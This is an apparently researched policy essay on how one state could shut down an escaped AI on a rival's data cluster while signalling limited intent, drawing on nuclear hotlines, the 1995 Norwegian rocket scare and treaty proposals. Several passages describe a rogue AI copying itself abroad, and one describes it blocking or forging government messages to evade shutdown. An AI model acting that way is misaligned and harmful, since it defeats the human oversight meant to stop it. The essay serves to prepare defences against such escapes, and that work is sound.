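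The rocket took off on 25 January. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in Russia's missile warning service, later said that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight. The Russian military also worried that the United States might explode one warhead at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before a massive attack, and a lone missile could fit that plan. Several Russian articles mention this fear, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020).

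The duty officers had no time to consult their superiors. They also remembered Mathias Rust, a German teenager who flew a light plane past Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed by Red Square, and they did not want to be blamed for another such failure. They followed their instructions and reported the rocket to Moscow.

Accounts differ on where Norway's notice got lost. The museum believes it never reached Russian officials, probably because of a bureaucratic error. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says Russia was among thirty countries that knew about the launch, but nobody told the radar technicians. Russia's army newspaper wrote in 2014 that Norway had warned Russia on time and that "something didn't work". Since both militaries' accounts say Russia was warned, the notice probably did arrive but went to the wrong people.

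The notice was also vague. According to one Russian account, it gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather. A radar officer who read it in December would have had to remember it through a 27-day launch window. If A warned B that it might disable a dangerous AI "this month", B's engineers would be little better prepared when the alarms went off.

### How close it came to war

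President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president to his commanders and can transmit an order to launch nuclear weapons. In the most alarming accounts, Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to give that order. Estimates of the alert's length range from about eight minutes to half an hour. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

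The alert ended safely because Russian officers saw within minutes that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Satellites were watching for American land-based missiles, so Yeltsin could probably see that no full-scale attack was under way. Relations with the United States were also fairly good. Chatham House compares the launch with two scares in 1983, a much tenser year, to study how the security environment affects such decisions.

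Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger three out of ten. He pointed out that Russia would not launch in response to a single missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. He also doubted that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and thought officials might have staged the briefcase scene the day after. They had a motive, because the war in Chechnya was making Russia look weak. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert did reach the briefcase automatically, but reportedly not the crews who would launch the missiles.

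Podvig is more convincing about the danger of a Russian launch than in his claim that the briefcase scene was staged. A launch would have broken Russian procedure as he describes it, but Yeltsin's own statement contradicts the claim of staging. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, took a middle position and told Congress that the Norwegian rocket had caused "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness", short of a full alert. Everyone agrees that the radar crews raised an alarm over a rocket they could have identified if they had seen the notice.

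The notice might not have prevented the alarm, because computers had automatically classified the rocket as a combat missile. But an officer who had read it could have told Moscow what the rocket probably was. B's duty engineer would need notice too. If A tells only B's foreign ministry about the takedown, the engineer will still report an attack or a fault, and B's cybersecurity agency will start looking for an enemy. A would also have to explain more than Norway did, because the rocket's path soon showed that it was harmless, and B will see no such evidence in an overheated server hall.

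A more recent launch is some evidence that notice prevents alarm when it reaches the right people. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It can carry nuclear warheads, but this one carried none. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving one shortly beforehand. No American nuclear alert is publicly known to have followed. American officers might have stayed calm even without the notice, since the missile was flying toward Ukraine.

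### The channels available

| Channel | Who is connected | Purpose | Known use in a crisis | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | The two leaders | Any crisis | Several, including the Six-Day War of 1967 | Minutes |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | US State Department and Russian defense ministry | Missile launches and arms control; cyber incidents since 2013 | Election warning, 2016; Oreshnik notice, 2024 | Minutes, at any hour |
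| Cyber voice line, 2013 | White House and Russian Security Council | Cyber incidents that could cause a crisis | None confirmed | Immediate, if it still works |
| UN contact directory, 2024 | Diplomats and technical staff in participating states | Serious cyber incidents | None publicly known | Depends on who answers |
| US-China leaders' line, 1998 | The two presidents | Any crisis | Refused in 1999 | Days, in that case |
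| US-China defense line, 2008 | The two defense ministries | Military incidents | Refused in 2023 | Depends on both sides agreeing to talk |
| US-China AI incident channel | Not announced | Serious incidents involving each side's own AI models | None known | Unknown |

The oldest of these lines was a response to slow communication in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet embassy had to send some messages by telegraph. According to Lawfare, the ambassador recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the hotline to an American working paper of December 1962, whose title mentioned accident, miscalculation and failure of communication as causes of war.

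The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the closest existing model for a takedown channel, because duty officers staff them around the clock and exchange messages in formats agreed beforehand. They were running in 1995, but they linked only Washington and Moscow, so Norway had to use ordinary diplomatic channels. If A or B were a country other than the United States or Russia, it would have the same problem.

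In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to let the centers also carry questions about cyber incidents, and added a telephone line between senior security officials. Obama's government used the centers' cyber link on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but its reply was reportedly noncommittal. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian security official said that the United States had closed its channel for cybersecurity talks. It is unclear whether the telephone line still works.

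The UN directory connects far more countries. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to contact about a serious cyber incident, and more than 100 states had joined by the end of 2024. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts are still reachable. But joining is voluntary, contacts have no duty to reply quickly, and a message sent at night or on a weekend helps only if someone is there to read it. For a takedown in the UAE that also affected India and Kenya, the directory might still be A's best way to find technical staff in all three countries.

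Two initiatives from November 2026 may eventually add to these channels. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China or Google. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

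The major powers disagree about what such a framework should do. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump opposes global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A framework limited to emergency contacts might be easier to agree on, because it would not restrict what anyone could build.

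### Calls that China did not take

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, but many Chinese believed the attack was deliberate. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, although the two countries had agreed on a leaders' hotline the year before. B's leaders might refuse A's call for similar reasons, since accepting an apology while angry crowds were in the streets could make them seem to excuse the attack.

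The Pentagon had a similar experience on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Six months earlier, China had canceled several military dialogues because US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

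These refusals suggest that China sometimes withholds contact when it is angry. Chinese officials may also have needed time to agree on what to say, and a call would not have helped them stop further damage in either case. A's call would give B information it needed urgently, such as a warning not to restart the cluster, so B might answer a call that it would otherwise refuse. In case it didn't, A should also send a written message that B's officials could read without agreeing to talk.

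The American and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, however, disagreements within the American government were slowing the memorandum, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. It is unclear whether they have signed the memorandum since.

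### The US-China AI channel

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal came four months after Trump and Xi ordered a channel for talks on AI, and Bessent kept the dispute over chip exports out of it (Stanciuc, 2026). The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced that they would create the channel and hold another round of talks in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

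They have said little about how it will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

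Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*), but China's official account described no specific safety mechanism. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open or that the November talks took place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami this month (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

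Even if the channel opens, it may not cover a takedown. By Bessent's description, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models, so if a Chinese AI escaped in China, Beijing would send the alert. An American message that the US had just disabled a Chinese cluster would concern another country's model, and no guidance has yet been published on what Beijing should do with such a message. The channel could still make a takedown less likely, because an early Chinese alert would let Washington ask Beijing to switch the AI off.

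Messages could also go to the wrong office, as Norway's notice apparently did. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent speaks for the American side. If finance and trade officials also run the incident channel, they will need a quick way to reach the people watching for cyberattacks and missile launches.

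Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A channel that depends on their friendship could fail when one of them leaves office or feels insulted. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September's agreements suggested an effort to make stability last longer.

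### What an AI emergency would need

The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it more narrowly. If a chatbot deleted a database and a Chinese duty officer received an urgent alert about an "SI incident", the officer might imagine something much worse. An agreed message format could define such terms in both languages in advance. In 2024, UN members asked for an optional message template that governments could adapt, for use with the contact directory.

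Each end of the line would also need someone who understood AI systems. A hotline operator can deliver A's message within minutes, but B's leaders will immediately ask whether an AI could have copied itself from that cluster. A technical officer on duty could at least tell them what to check. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two governments also plan to share practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could give the staff at each end some experience of working together.

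None of the government communication lines in the table includes a cloud company, although a cloud company could carry out the mildest takedown by suspending an account. Microsoft's signature on the Paris Call is a small step toward including companies. If A's officials could reach the provider's security staff and B's government at the same time, they might stop the AI without overheating the hospital's servers. But the provider might hesitate to act on a foreign government's request, so B would have to decide beforehand who could approve one.

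The line would have to withstand interference by an escaped AI, which could block A's warning, change the name of the building or forge a reassuring reply from B. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a project called CATALINK to build a communications system that keeps working in a crisis. To detect forgeries, the governments could exchange secret keys by courier and attach to each message a short code calculated from the key and the text. If the text were changed, the code would no longer match. The AI could still cut the line, and it could forge messages if it stole the key, so the equipment would have to stay off ordinary networks.

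Staff would also need practice. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline traditionally exchanged test messages every hour. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes learning from existing arrangements such as the two countries' military maritime agreement. China canceled the maritime talks, among others, over Pelosi's visit. The two governments could agree to keep an AI emergency line open whatever else they suspended, and to test whether someone answers it at night.

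## How an emergency shutdown could show limited intent

Even if A's message reaches the right officer in B within minutes, B's leaders will judge A by what it does to their computers. Some ways of stopping an AI would look like an act of war no matter how honestly A explained them.

### A nuclear pulse and a police operation

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do quickly and alone against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. The study covers three options: exploding nuclear warheads at high altitude to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer did not expect any of them to work reliably.

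Other countries could not tell the pulse from the start of a nuclear war. Their radars would detect missiles carrying warheads, and their power grids and communications would then fail, which is what an attacker would want before a larger strike. In 1995, Russian officers feared such a blast when they were tracking a single research rocket. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Without credible signals of intent, the attack "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and even partner countries might respond with nuclear weapons. Explaining the attack afterward would do little good, because losing electricity harms a country just as much whatever the attacker's motive.

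A global internet shutdown would be less frightening, but it would cut many of the communication lines A would need to explain its actions. The AI tools would have to break into computers everywhere to find the rogue system, so B's defenders would probably take them for malware. Vermeer also warns that people could lose control of the tools. Where officials know which machines to stop, Vermeer favors more local measures, such as cutting power to a data center.

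In January 2021, police in several countries disabled the network behind Emotet, malware whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. No government is known to have regarded the operation as an attack, though the network had several hundred servers worldwide. Police and prosecutors from eight countries, including Ukraine, Germany and the United States, took control of the network and shut it down from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They redirected victims' computers to police-controlled servers and sent information to national computer emergency teams, which could warn the owners.

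Like A, the police entered computer systems without the operators' consent. But Ukraine did not have to guess what foreigners were doing in its networks, because its own police took part. They identified two Ukrainian suspects and released a video of officers raiding a home, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

A would struggle to copy the Emotet takedown in an emergency, because it followed a two-year investigation, as DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reported. None of the eight governments had a reason to keep Emotet running, whereas B might have spent billions on its AI. Criminals had Emotet working again by November 2021, so even a well-prepared joint operation may not stop a system permanently.

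### Letting B switch it off

The foreign state, A, would reassure the host state, B, most by asking B to switch off its own cluster. A saboteur would hesitate to ask, because B's engineers could inspect the machines first and might find nothing wrong, and B could start guarding the named cluster. But false alarms are easy to raise, and if each one interrupted B's training for two days, a rival could slow B's program with warnings alone. B would therefore want evidence before it acted, and it might still refuse.

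*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes installing automatic "circuit breakers" that disconnect AI systems when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Governments could agree beforehand on how to use them across borders, so that B's own equipment would stop the cluster.

Gruetzemacher recommends breakers mainly for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For an AI that resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers a series of deliberate steps, with more senior officials authorizing the more drastic ones. The paper also recommends that breakers disconnect the system by default if they are compromised. This is a sensible protection against an AI, but it would let a saboteur stop B's cluster by tampering with the breaker.

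### Limiting the damage

Disabling one cluster is easier to excuse than disabling ten, unless that one cluster was most of B's AI program. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. The mildest affects at most a single data center, the next restricts networks and computing more widely, and the most severe shuts down power and other essential infrastructure.

According to the paper, an emergency is unlikely ever to require disabling just two or three data centers, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably be in many places. A narrow shutdown may therefore work only soon after an escape. If A acted later, any effective action would look to B like a broad attack.

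A saboteur would lose most of its gain if the effects were reversible, since B could resume work in days instead of waiting months for new chips. But the AI's files would survive too, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before eliminating the threat restores the original situation. A would therefore want B's hardware to survive but also want a say in when B turned it on again. B's leaders might resent that foreign veto more than the loss of a few machines.

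Sparing hospitals, government offices and military command systems is weak evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur who cares only about AI has no reason to hit them. It is better evidence against a first strike, since a state about to invade would want to cut off B's commanders. But A can spare only the systems it can identify, and if B listed its most sensitive systems, A could use the list to choose targets. B could instead declare only the clusters that run nothing but AI work. MAIM's proponents also want AI data centers far from cities, which might keep hospital records from being stored in the same buildings.

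### Claims and witnesses

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let a state disable AI hardware abroad as a last resort. The state would have to publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and equipment it was targeting, and the conditions under which it promised to stop. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

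A saboteur could publish such a statement too, but would risk exposure if it named one cluster and then attacked three. Private assurances carry no such risk, so they prove little. Patell and Guest (2026) call them "cheap talk" in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The draft treaty requires the public statement when the action begins "or as soon as security permits", and a government with something to hide could use that phrase to delay for weeks. An honest government might also delay, because publishing its evidence could expose its spies.

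Independent witnesses would be a greater danger to a saboteur who had invented the emergency than to a state responding to a real one. Under the draft treaty, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's executive council. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers.

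B would be reluctant to let foreigners into a building that held its defense ministry's data. For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access. That would protect B's secrets but leave the witnesses with less to report.

### What A could give up afterward

A could tell B how it got in and help B fix the vulnerability. A saboteur who did this could not use the same route again, and neither could a general who wanted it for a war. A sincere government would also lose access that it might need to stop another copy of the AI. B also could not confirm that A had revealed everything. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem in proving that a country has no secret AI systems.

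Their paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of the reasoning applies to a takedown. They call a cost "sunk" if a state bears it no matter what it does later. When the potential gain is large enough, an aggressive state will accept such costs as readily as a peaceful one, and may benefit more from appearing peaceful.

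B should therefore learn little if A pays the hospital's bills, since a state that had just gained a year in the AI race could easily afford them. Replacing B's lost chips would be more convincing because it would give back some of the time B had lost. But A's export controls might forbid this, and B might suspect that any technicians who came with the chips were spies. A neutral country could deliver and install the chips if A's laws allowed the sale.

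A pause in A's comparable AI work would also help, but B would worry that A might resume early. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that a state recovers only if it keeps its word. A could house many of its own AI chips in a country it did not control and keep using them remotely for permitted work. If A broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in such arrangements. The chips might seem a trivial loss to a state that expected AI to make it dominant, and A's next government might have different intentions. A would also have to move the chips before the crisis for the threat of losing them to matter in its first days.

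### Transparency before a crisis

Vermeer concludes that states need to plan and coordinate before an AI escapes, because there would be no time to begin afterward. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments improve international coordination.

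Officials are currently likely to be thinking about sabotage. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for protecting AI. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and better sharing of threat and incident information second. Research on how an AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness. If B's officials had funded such research, they would at least know of another explanation when a cluster failed.

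The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also make AI computing much more transparent. Any concentration of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors and cameras would track how operators used the chips. The executive council might also have a remote off switch to use when it could not verify compliance.

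Under such a system, A could ask the council to switch off B's cluster through a mechanism that B had accepted in advance. B could then ask the inspectors whether A's clusters were idle. B would still have to trust that no hacker or rival could use the switch. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology probably has security holes, so at first they would rely on inspectors at the site or keep the chips off.

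The parties would also promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocative or retaliate for them, and the council would review each action afterward. B might find this promise hard to keep if patients had died. The permission covers only actions against those who develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty, and B might have broken no rule when a permitted AI escaped. The ordinary complaints procedure would be too slow for A, because B would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, but the draft lets states skip the usual preliminary steps in an emergency.

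Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty proposed in their paper, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. A and B could begin with much smaller steps, such as agreeing on a shared message format and a list of clusters used only for AI.

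### One night in B

Suppose A and B have agreed on those two things and named emergency contacts, but have not signed a treaty. The defense ministry's payroll and some of its logistics systems run in the same building as the AI cluster.

At nine on Saturday evening, A's officials conclude that the AI is copying itself to machines abroad. Half an hour later, A sends a written alert to B's duty officer, naming the cluster and one machine in a neutral country that holds a copy. The neutral country's computer emergency team confirms the copy at eleven. B calls the developer, who insists that nothing is wrong.

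B's ministers meet in person at midnight. The defense minister suspects A wants to see which systems B will rush to protect, and asks for time to move the logistics work elsewhere. A replies that it can wait only until three, and admits it will act alone if B does not. At twenty to three, the ministers agree to switch off the AI cluster. B's engineers do so at three and leave the rest of the building running.

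A immediately publishes its reasons and its conditions for ending the operation, and announces a pause in its own comparable work. On Tuesday, observers from the neutral country begin examining the evidence and checking that A has paused its work. Two weeks later, B removes the AI's files and restarts the cluster for other work while the observers watch.

The table compares B's likely readings with those in the original example, in which A acts alone and says nothing until B accuses it.

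| Time | A acts alone and says nothing | A uses the features described above |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 9:30 p.m. | B has noticed nothing | A may be inventing a danger to slow B's AI program |
| 11 p.m. | B has still noticed nothing | Something may have escaped, but A could have planted the copy |
| Midnight | B has still noticed nothing | A may be testing how B protects its military systems |
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | A fault, or an attack that has reached the defense ministry | B's own decision, made under foreign pressure |
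| 6 a.m. | Sabotage or the start of a war, once engineers find an intruder | War is unlikely, because the ministry's systems still work and nothing else has failed |
| Noon | A rival's operation, with more attacks possible | A real emergency, though A may be glad of the delay to B's program |
| Tuesday | Sabotage; A's late explanation sounds like an excuse | Sabotage is less likely if the observers confirm the escape and the pause |
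| Two weeks later | B restarts the AI, thinking the danger was a pretext | A was probably sincere, but B should prepare to act faster itself |

Some suspicion remains even in the better version. B's ministers may wonder how A learned so much about a cluster on their soil. They may also fear that A copied the defense ministry's data, and A cannot prove that it didn't. B's own logs could ease that fear if they show that nobody entered the ministry's servers.

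The outcome could still be bad despite the preparation. If B's ministers were still arguing at three and A disabled the cluster on its own, B would know who had done it and why, so it would be less likely to mistake the shutdown for a first strike. But B would also know that A had overridden its government, and its defense minister might have raised military readiness while waiting for the deadline. If the AI had used those hours to copy itself elsewhere, A would have angered B without stopping the AI.

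### Reassurance takes time

The features that would reassure B most also take the longest to do so. B needs hours to inspect the cluster and switch it off, outside witnesses may need days to reach a conclusion, and a pause is weak evidence at first. B may have to decide whether to raise its military readiness long before then.

Some features also conflict. A can spare the hospital and the ministry only if it knows the building well, and that could require months of the hidden access that B would find most alarming. If A gives up that access afterward, it may be unable to carry out an equally narrow takedown when another copy appears. Preserving B's chips reassures B, but A might feel safer if they were destroyed.

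A can limit the damage and call B as it acts, even without warning B in advance. If A thinks the AI will copy itself abroad within 20 minutes, it may not have time to do much more. B would then have to decide what to believe based on the phone call, which systems still worked, and whatever the two governments had arranged beforehand.
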